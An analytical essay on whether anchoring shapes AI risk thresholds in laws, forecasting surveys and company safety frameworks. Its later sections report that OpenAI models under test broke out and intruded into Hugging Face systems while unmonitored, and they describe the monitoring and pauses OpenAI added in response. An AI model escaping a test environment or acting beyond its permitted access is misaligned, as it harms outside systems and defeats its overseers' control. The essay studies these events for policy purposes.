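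In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less, although the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random. In *What have I just done?*, however, anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour, which they should know about as well as anything, as much as their judgments of other people's.

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions and found an average effect of 0.91 between high and low anchors, or 0.62 after correcting for missing negative results. Legal professionals, a group that included law students, anchored slightly less than lay people (0.84 against 0.94), but the difference could be due to chance. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that existing tests don't reliably identify who is prone to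 anchoring. This makes it hard for committees to solve the problem by choosing resistant members.

Thresholds differ from most of the quantities in these experiments because they are partly a matter of preference. How much harm a society should tolerate before a law applies has no correct answer, unlike the number of African countries in the United Nations. The price somebody would pay for a product is a closer comparison. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of such prices, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. So the lack of a correct answer does not necessarily make anchors especially powerful.

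The results are much weaker for incidental anchors, numbers that are merely present in the surroundings. In a 2008 paper, Critcher and Gilovich reported that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* describes three later studies that used the same basic method and found no statistically significant effect. The usual large effect appeared when the researchers first asked people to compare a price with an anchor. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, a record of replications, also lists a large international project that repeated one of the original experiments and found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original.

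Incidental anchors may still have some effect when they are closely related to the judgment. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* discusses 1,477 sales at classic-car auctions, in which the price of the previous car had a small effect (about 0.2) on the price of the next. The bidders had just watched people pay that price for a similar product, which is very different from reading a number in a restaurant's name.

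A direct comparison isn't always necessary, since the German law students followed the lawyers' demands without one. But those demands were central to the case, so students had good reason to think about them. The comparison may matter more when the number comes from a less relevant source. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite an earlier experiment by Englich in which a heckler in court shouted what the sentence should be. The heckler's number influenced participants who had to evaluate it, but the effect could disappear when they didn't have to.

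### What happens when a committee sets a threshold

A committee amending a bill is in almost the same position as the people in the standard anchoring experiments. The draft contains a figure of $1 billion, and members discuss whether that is too high or too low before they settle on their own. The anchor is in the same unit as the figure they must choose, and it comes from a source that presumably had reasons for it. Each of these conditions strengthens anchoring, although the last also makes it sensible to move somewhat toward the anchor. Mowshowitz's worry that Anthropic's draft bill could become an anchor for Congress therefore has reasonable experimental support.

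A recent incident is usually a weaker anchor. A legislator who reads about a $1.4 billion loss in a headline has only seen the number in passing. Many AI incidents provide no usable number at all. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, became famous without a death toll or an agreed cost. The experiments give little reason to think that such incidents directly shift the figures in a law, though they could still influence the law through fear or politics.

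This changes when somebody asks whether the proposed threshold would have covered the incident. That is a sensible question for a hearing, but it makes everybody compare the threshold with the incident's cost. If a bill's threshold is $2 billion and the ports lost $1.4 billion, members may look for a figure just below $1.4 billion so that the law would have applied. Some would do this on purpose, to catch similar accidents, and others might find it hard to think of a figure far from the one under discussion.

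Experts on a committee are probably less protected from anchoring than their knowledge of AI suggests. They may know a lot about how models fail, but that doesn't settle whether duties should begin at 50 deaths or 20. Englich's judges had a penal code, a detailed file and years of practice, and judges who read the same shoplifting file still chose anything from acquittal to 15 months.

Rounding to a power of ten could hide or exaggerate an anchor's effect on a compute threshold. Suppose a committee would have chosen 10^25 operations on its own, and a proposal of 10^26 pulls it 36% of the way there on a logarithmic scale. The committee would arrive at 10^25.36, or about 2.3 × 10^25, and round down to 10^25, so the final law would show no effect from the anchor. With a pull of 55%, it would round up to 10^26, making the threshold ten times higher.

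Nobody appears to have tested anchoring on people who set AI thresholds. The main difficulty is that an incident's cost is real information, so two groups who learn about different incidents should give somewhat different answers even without anchoring. An experiment could avoid this by giving everyone the same list of ten accidents, including one that cost $200 million and one that cost $1.4 billion. Half the participants would first say whether a harm threshold should be above or below $200 million, and the other half would do the same for $1.4 billion. Everyone would then choose a threshold. Since both halves would have the same information, any systematic gap between their thresholds would be due to anchoring.

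Two more groups could each read a briefing with one of the two accidents on its cover and no comparison question, to test whether a prominent incident is enough to produce the effect. Participants should also estimate how likely such accidents are, to show whether the anchor changes their beliefs about the danger or only the number they write down. They could then discuss the threshold in committees and choose again, because an effect that disappears in discussion would matter much less for real laws.

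To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, researchers would need about 100 people in each group. That many legislators and company safety staff may not agree to take part. But Schuett and colleagues persuaded 166 experts to answer a long survey about thresholds, and two groups of 83 would give the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.44.

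## Do the figures in forecasting questions shift risk estimates?

Nobody has tested this on people who set AI thresholds, but a few forecasting researchers have done something similar. Every question about AI risk needs an answer format, a deadline and often a harm threshold, and these researchers checked how much such choices affect the answers. In one survey, changing how the question was asked lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

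### Percentages and "1 in X"

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, estimated the chances of various global disasters. It also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the Institute, describes the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

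The Institute then surveyed the same group again about ten events of known probability. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
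|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A difference this large could decide whether the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a country limited the risk of extinction from AI to one in a million per year. A 2% risk by 2100, spread evenly over roughly 80 years, is one in 4,000 per year, or 250 times the limit. A risk of 1 in 30 million over the same period is one in 2.4 billion per year, or 1/2,400 of the limit.

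The question format changed respondents' estimates far more than their sense of how the dangers compare. When they answered in percentages, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes, and in the "1 in X" version it was 50%. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person thinks. Many respondents may have had a view like "unlikely, and AI would be a large part of it", with no number attached. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15%.

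### Is this anchoring?

The survey changed the answer format and the examples together, so it isn't a clean test of anchoring, though it is often cited as evidence of it. Either change could have produced much of the difference. People usually see percentages in contexts like elections and weather forecasts, where most numbers are between 5% and 95%, and they see "1 in a million" in contexts like lotteries. Writing 1 in 15 million as a percentage takes five zeros after the decimal point, and few people would do that unprompted. The examples could have worked as anchors, but they could also have taught people how small probabilities work. And since everybody had already answered once, some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high.

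Some evidence suggests that small probabilities confuse people. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate route to it. If a disaster could happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 6% chance, the total is 30%, but somebody who has read "6%" five times may give a lower figure. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

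A small group can't explain the extinction results, though, because those are medians. A median of 1 in 15 million means that at least half of the respondents gave that answer or a lower one.

To separate the possible causes, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, with each group answering only once. Here is a set of made-up medians for such an experiment:

| Answer format | No examples | Ten examples |
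|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15 million |

In this invented result, changing the format alone lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, and adding the examples alone lowers it by a factor of 1,000. If the two effects multiplied, the group given both changes would answer 1 in 2 million. It answers 1 in 15 million, so the format and the examples strengthen each other. The Institute's survey only had the top-left and bottom-right groups, so its results can't be used to work out how much each change contributed.

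Even this design wouldn't show whether the examples acted as anchors or only taught people how to use the scale. For that, researchers would need another pair of groups with a list of more common events, such as rolling a five with a die or dying in a car crash. The new list should lead to higher estimates than the original if the examples are anchors, and to similar estimates if they only teach people how to use the scale.

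The Institute ran a similar test in a further survey. It removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Anchoring would predict this, but Karger points out that these people may only have meant that the risk is very low. If so, they have no stable estimate for an anchor to distort, which is arguably worse for anyone who wants to use their answers to set a risk threshold.

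Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was at least 20 times too low. The lightning figure helped only because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning, and that comparison is much harder to make for AI.

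Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests which ways of asking questions produce the most accurate estimates of rare events. It uses questions with known answers, like the one about stings. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others, but Karger was not yet confident that the results would hold up.

At that point the Institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters, and it is still unclear how they would respond. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that the effect on the public was so large that experts could be far less susceptible and still change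 their estimates a thousandfold. The estate agents and lawyers in the previous section are a reason to take that reply seriously.

The experts at least use small numbers without prompting. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. Their median estimate was 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, if AI progress is slow. So they did not treat 1% as the lowest possible answer, though many members of the public may have.

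### Asking for a year or a probability

AI researchers' predictions also depend on how the question is phrased. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators, asked some participants for the year by which an event would have a given chance, such as 50%, of having happened. It asked others for the probability that the event would have happened by a given year. A researcher with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both, but the answers differed between the two versions in all of the survey's prediction questions.

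Katja Grace, who led the survey, reported that people tended to predict later dates when they had to give a probability than when they had to name a year. The typical researcher asked to name a year expected a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, while the typical researcher asked for the probability at 40 years said 30%. The numbers in the questions may have acted as anchors. Seeing "50%" may have led researchers to think in terms of an even chance, and seeing a list of distant years may have made a late date feel reasonable. There are other explanations, and the survey was not designed to distinguish between them.

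AI Impacts dealt with the problem by averaging the two sets of answers, and it used both versions again in later surveys. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it works well only if the errors are in opposite directions and about equally large. Experiments on more ordinary forecasts, such as exchange rates, suggest that asking for the value at a fixed probability gives more reliable answers, which for AI timelines would mean asking for the year. Reliability in this sense helps identify good forecasters, but a reliable method can still consistently give dates that are too early.

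A seemingly minor change in wording can matter even more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that they could do every occupation by 2116. Some of the 69-year gap could reflect a real difference, since people may think that a job is more than a set of tasks, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

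Survey organizers sometimes misinterpret their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025 it reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

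These can be very different numbers, as titotal shows with an intermediate version of the question, which asks how likely the panel as a whole is to pick "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it weren't. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The Institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not affect the main findings of its report.

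Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also thought that the question's three scenarios could have anchored the experts. The "slow" scenario already included robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Experts who expected less had no slower option, and may have concluded that the researchers considered this much progress a safe minimum to assume. One of the report's authors replied that people could choose "slow" as the best match even if they expected less. Fast progress since then, particularly in programming, has made the slow scenario look less ambitious than Bouchard thought, but finding out whether the scenarios influenced the answers would require giving some of the panel a different set.

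### The harm thresholds in three sets of forecasts

The main forecasts of AI disasters use very different harm thresholds:

| Forecast | Harm threshold | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller disaster | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, larger disaster | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% |
| LEAP, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% |
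| LEAP, superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP, public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 35% |
| MIT's study, AI with dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

The Metaculus forecasts are from late 2025, when they appeared as related questions beside one by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). They also used a $1 billion threshold, asking whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster of that size in a G20 country by the end of 2024. The 84 people who answered put the chance at around 1%, and no such disaster happened.

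It isn't clear why Metaculus's larger disaster has ten times as many deaths as the smaller one but 200 times as much damage. The Institute's summary also doesn't explain why the LEAP question combines 50 deaths with $100 billion.

A question on Manifold, another forecasting site, concerns an AI disaster causing $1 billion in damage. Unusually, it states how to convert deaths into dollars, counting each death as $10 million, a rate that several of the laws and definitions in the earlier comparison also imply. An accident that kills 40 people and causes $600 million in damage would count under this rule but not under the Metaculus question, where neither figure is high enough by itself.

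MIT's study has the best-documented threshold. In the full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain that they needed one scale for very different kinds of harm. They drew on the best one they could find, which came from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, and from work by Simon Mylius. This supports the copying view, at least for surveys. Reusing a scale is reasonable because it makes studies easier to compare, but that doesn't explain why the earlier scale had those numbers.

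The same event can get very different ratings on these scales. An AI accident that kills 50 people is a "major" harm event in the LEAP survey but only "substantial" on MIT's five-point scale, where that middle level covers 1 to 99 casualties. The next level, "severe", goes up to a million deaths. For financial loss, Saeri and colleagues describe "severe" as $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" as more than $100 billion, so it's unclear where an expert should put a loss of $50 billion.

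### Which differences are real?

Forecasts should change when a harm threshold changes, because a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is less likely than one that kills at least 100. The important question is whether they change by the right amount.

When a threshold can be met by either a number of deaths or an amount of damage, the answer depends mostly on whichever is easier to reach. In the LEAP question, that is surely the 50 deaths, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, while very few disasters have cost $100 billion. In MIT's study, $100 billion is much easier to reach than a million deaths. So although both contain the same dollar figure, the LEAP forecast is mainly about fairly small fatal accidents, and the MIT forecast is mainly about enormous financial losses or damage to things like democracy and privacy.

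This makes it strange that forecasts for the bigger disasters are often higher. Besides the 2050 estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major harm event would happen, if one did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the medians, which is only approximate, gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

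Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance to a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by almost the same date. Both thresholds are higher than LEAP's, and the disaster has to come from an AI malfunction, not merely be "AI-driven". Unless the detailed definitions differ in some unexpected way, it should be much less likely than LEAP's event, but the Metaculus forecast is more than twice as high.

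The two groups of forecasters may simply disagree about AI. Metaculus users could also have anchored on the 80% forecast for the smaller disaster, but this is speculation. Forecasts for a series of thresholds can also go wrong in more basic ways. At one point, Manifold users gave a 55% chance that AI would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that it would kill at least 10,000, although the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. Very few people had traded on those questions, so this was probably carelessness rather than a sign of how people judge risk.

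MIT's percentages have a different problem. For each of 24 risks, its experts divided 100% among the five levels of severity instead of giving a single probability of catastrophe. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people asked to do this tend to start from an even split among the categories and adjust too little. With five levels, an even split gives catastrophe 20%. If an expert believes that a risk has a 1% chance of becoming catastrophic, but gives an answer a quarter of the way from 1% to 20%, that answer would be about 6%.

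Nobody has tested this on MIT's experts, but it would help explain why they gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, a more than 5% chance of catastrophe even with some extra safeguards. The experts clearly did not just divide the probability evenly, because an even split would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and they gave AI with dangerous capabilities 3.49. Still, a scale with three catastrophic levels and two milder ones might have produced much higher estimates of catastrophe. Researchers could check by giving half the experts that version.

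The study also reports means, while the LEAP survey reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%. The mean is especially sensitive to such outliers when probabilities are small, because if the true figure is 1%, an expert's answer can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99.

The most repeated finding from MIT's study is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes additional measures. MIT's website adds that most established risk management frameworks would call a chance that high "intolerable". But Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% as a way to compare risks rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it. They also doubt whether the harms at each level are equally bad. Permanent authoritarian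 rule, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million. Small changes to the scale would mostly affect the count of 18, and would probably not bring the estimate for the worst risk, which has a 95% range of about 17% to 26%, below 10%.

None of these comparisons shows directly that a harm threshold in a question acts as an anchor, because the surveys had different participants, deadlines and definitions. Researchers could easily test this with forecasters by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for people who set thresholds. Half of the forecasters would first estimate the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths, and the other half the chance of one with at least 50,000. Everyone would then answer the same question about 1,000 deaths.

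A question can also ask for an amount instead of supplying a threshold, as the LEAP survey did for cybercrime. Experts predicted that losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. People can still anchor on a known total, such as the nearly $21 billion reported in 2025, but that total is at least informative about future losses. AI disasters have no comparable yearly total.

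### Forecasts after the July 2026 incidents

The July 2026 security incidents, in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests, could have been used to test how vivid cases affect forecasts, but the LEAP survey closed on June 10, before they happened. It is unclear whether forecasts of AI disasters changed afterwards, or whether any change lasted.

Forecasts can move quickly after AI news. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through a survey described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and people who answered after the announcement generally predicted faster progress on a test of AI research skills. They had probably learned from the announcement, since o3's reported results were direct evidence about those skills, but later respondents may also have differed from earlier ones. A security incident is less direct evidence about a disaster with 50 deaths, because it shows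 what a model will do in one setting but not how often that behavior leads to deaths.

The LEAP answers give a rough idea of how far an expert should have moved. A 62% chance by the end of 2050 equals just under 4% a year if the risk stays constant. The experts' estimate for 2035, about 31%, implies nearly the same yearly rate. If the July incidents convinced an expert that the yearly risk was a quarter higher, the estimate for 2050 would rise to 70%, the same as the superforecasters' earlier estimate. A rise to 90% would be justified only if the yearly risk more than doubled.

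A large rise would also be hard to defend because people who already expected AI to cause serious security problems had less to learn from July than people who had never considered the possibility. When LEAP's forecasters explained what they thought would cause a major harm event, their most common answers were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

Even a clear rise in forecasts after July might not be due to the incidents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society in the nine months to spring 2026. Metaculus's forecast for the larger disaster had also risen during 2025, from 25% to 40%, while the forecast for the smaller one was 80% both times. To isolate the effect of the incidents, researchers would have to compare security questions with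 questions unrelated to the incidents, such as those about household robots, and see whether the security forecasts rose more.

It is also unclear whether anyone has used numbers from the incidents in new forecasting questions. The break-in at Hugging Face had no death toll or agreed cost to copy, so it may have influenced the kinds of event people ask about, such as whether a model will escape from a test again, more than the numbers in the questions.

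LEAP could settle some of this by repeating its question about 50 deaths or $100 billion several times over the next few years. A single survey soon after the incidents would have shown only the immediate reaction. If estimates rise and then fall back without reassuring new evidence, the forecasters will have behaved like the homeowners who bought flood insurance after a flood and later dropped it.

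## Did AI companies change their thresholds because of incidents?

A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law, so a vivid case should affect company thresholds first. Three companies have revised their frameworks often enough to check whether incidents changed their thresholds. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

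Most of these companies' thresholds contain no numbers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, but only two of the twelve relied heavily on numerical test scores. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. An incident could therefore affect these thresholds mainly by changing which capabilities a company tracks, what the company must do at a threshold, or how readily it decides that a model has reached one.

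Companies also reveal little about how they originally chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared the 2025 frameworks, found no explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that Anthropic admitted being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The reasons companies give for later changes are therefore some of the best evidence available, though companies have an interest in giving reasons that reflect well on them.

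### Seven revisions before the summer of 2026

The table covers the main revisions from October 2024 to February 2026, before that summer's security incidents.

| Revision | Before | After | Stated reason | Salient case shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided triggered stronger safeguards | Such abilities trigger more testing | Lessons from the first year; flexibility | None obvious |
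| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | No level for deceptive models | Two levels for models that could undermine human control | Further research and expert advice | Widely reported experiments on deceptive models, December 2024 |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | One weapons threshold, for help to people with basic technical training | A second one, for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify when existing safeguards would not be enough | None obvious |
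| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Four risk levels; persuasion tracked | Two levels, High and Critical; persuasion dropped; safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a risky model without them | Focus on severe, measurable harms; competition | DeepSeek's sudden popularity, January 2025 |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covered sophisticated insiders | Standard excludes them | Change in the standard's scope | None obvious |
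| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No level for manipulation | Exploratory level for harmful manipulation | Research on how AI manipulates people | Lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, August 2025 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | Whether to pause depends partly on what rivals do | Pausing alone would achieve little | Hackers' use of Claude, disclosed November 2025 |

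None of the reasons companies gave for changing their thresholds is an accident or an attack. Several revisions did follow a memorable case, but such cases are common, so the timing is weak evidence that the case caused the revision. If notable AI incidents made the news at random times, once every two months on average, a revision on a randomly chosen date would have a 78% chance (1 − e^−1.5) of following one within three months. Whether the case and the revision concern the same danger is more informative.

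Manipulation is the best match between an incident and a threshold change. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, a lawsuit in August alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager's suicide, and Google DeepMind added its manipulation level in September. This timing is consistent with the case having influenced Google DeepMind. But the lawsuit was about one vulnerable person's conversations with a chatbot, whereas the new level concerns people misusing a model to change beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind had also been researching manipulation for some time. The publicity may have made the level easier to approve, but the level is not an obvious response to the lawsuit.

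### When companies loosened their rules

Four of the seven revisions loosened part of a policy, which is hard to explain if vivid cases are the main influence on thresholds. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. Three months later, the company weakened its promise to pause. Competition outweighed any effect the hacking may have had on that decision.

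OpenAI's 2025 revision allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly. A reasonable argument for this provision is that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers protects fewer people if the capability is already freely available elsewhere. But if one company lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's release, that can give a third company a reason to do the same.

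In May 2025, Anthropic changed the safeguards that a model needs at a threshold, but not the threshold itself. The company narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The original standard may have been unrealistic, because insiders who are highly skilled or backed by a government are very hard to stop, but the timing is still awkward because a product was about to be released.

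Rewording can also loosen or tighten a threshold without anyone announcing it. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions changed its weapons threshold from a substantial increase in the ability to cause a "mass casualty event" to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new wording could cover economic damage that kills nobody, which would make it broader. The baseline for comparison is a world without generative AI, so competitors' models should not make a new model's contribution look smaller. How strict the threshold is in practice depends on what the company's staff count as severe.

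### Changes that followed tests and laws

OpenAI's next change was a response to its own test results. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published in December 2025, reported that its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. The company kept its definition of the High level for cybersecurity but began planning as though each new model could reach it, without waiting for proof.

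A threshold is stricter in practice when a company adds safeguards unless it can rule the capability out. If evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model meets the definition, that company would add safeguards, while one that waits for a demonstration would not. Anthropic disclosed the hacking campaign a few weeks before OpenAI's announcement, which may have added to the concern, but test scores had nearly tripled in three months, and that would have justified the change anyway.

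In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in response to a new law. According to OpenAI (2026), the document explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the new framework defines systemic risk using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. These are California's figures, which supports the view that companies copy their thresholds from the law.

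OpenAI now uses two very different harm thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is at least 40 times as many deaths and 200 times as much damage as the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently, because the older document reflects OpenAI's own evolving practices and sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Both definitions may suit their purposes, but it would be odd to describe either as the amount of harm OpenAI considers unacceptable.

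### Three announcements about Astra

The events of summer 2026 are the best test of whether an incident can change a company's thresholds. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models with reduced safeguards when they broke into systems at Hugging Face. Three announcements followed within about six weeks, about the breach and a different, unreleased model called Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including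 GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it requires them during development too, even if nobody plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as the framework required. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

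On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described broader changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It now required stronger barriers between the internet and any system that runs model-written code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

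On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer when somebody opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days before the announcement.

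The definition of Critical did not change during these events. Its two conditions are the same in the August and September posts. OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework, but as of early December the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI changed its monitoring, security and training schedule, and applied the old definition to a new model.

Even with a fixed definition, a recent incident could affect whether people think a model has met it. OpenAI's evaluators had to decide what counts as "many" critical systems only weeks after models had broken into a real one. The September post's evidence comes mainly from a browser and an operating system, so the conclusion required some judgment. The post's opening summary also describes attacks developed "without a person guiding each step", slightly weaker than the definition's "without human intervention". Still, attacks on two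 of the best-defended kinds of software are strong evidence, and it would be hard to argue that news coverage alone made Astra look dangerous.

### Which cause explains which measure?

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios reported OpenAI as saying that they were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. The weaker claim, in Axios, is easy to accept because OpenAI also had the Astra results. Whether the stronger claim, in Fortune, holds depends on which measure is considered.

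| Measure | Applies to | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in running advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Research computers | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Latest models meant for release | Mostly the breach |
| Pause in work that lacks the new security controls | Astra | The Astra results |
| Monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Astra | The Astra results |
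| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that use tools | Models of "Sol capability or higher" | Mostly the breach |

The dates and OpenAI's own descriptions support most of these judgments. OpenAI paused advanced models on its research computers "immediately following" the breach, before it announced anything about Astra. In its September post, OpenAI said the two-week training pause came after the breach and was meant to harden the training systems. Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools began on 7 August, the day of the Astra announcement.

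The monitoring of Sol-level models is the most revealing change. Reaching the Critical level can't have triggered it, because Sol was only at the High level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports a simpler explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and the breach showed that this was too narrow.

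This looks mostly like learning by the test for justified change. The breach showed that a model below the Critical level could cause real harm during development, when the framework's strictest duties did not yet apply. OpenAI responded by adding a duty at a lower level. It also acted on the Astra results, which came from internal tests that harmed nobody. A company responding only to bad publicity would have had less reason to act on them.

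It is harder to judge whether the response was the right size. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so if OpenAI spends $100 million on running them, it spends about $20 million more on monitoring. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely another breach is and how many breaches the monitoring would stop, and OpenAI has published neither estimate. It will be more informative to see whether OpenAI still requires monitoring at that price after a few years without a breach.

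OpenAI has reasons to play down the breach as a cause, since pausing because a framework required it makes the company look better prepared than pausing because of an escape. But when asking governments for stricter rules, it has emphasized the breach. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that OpenAI's investigations of the incident show why the whole industry needs stronger standards. That can be true even if the framework required the pause.

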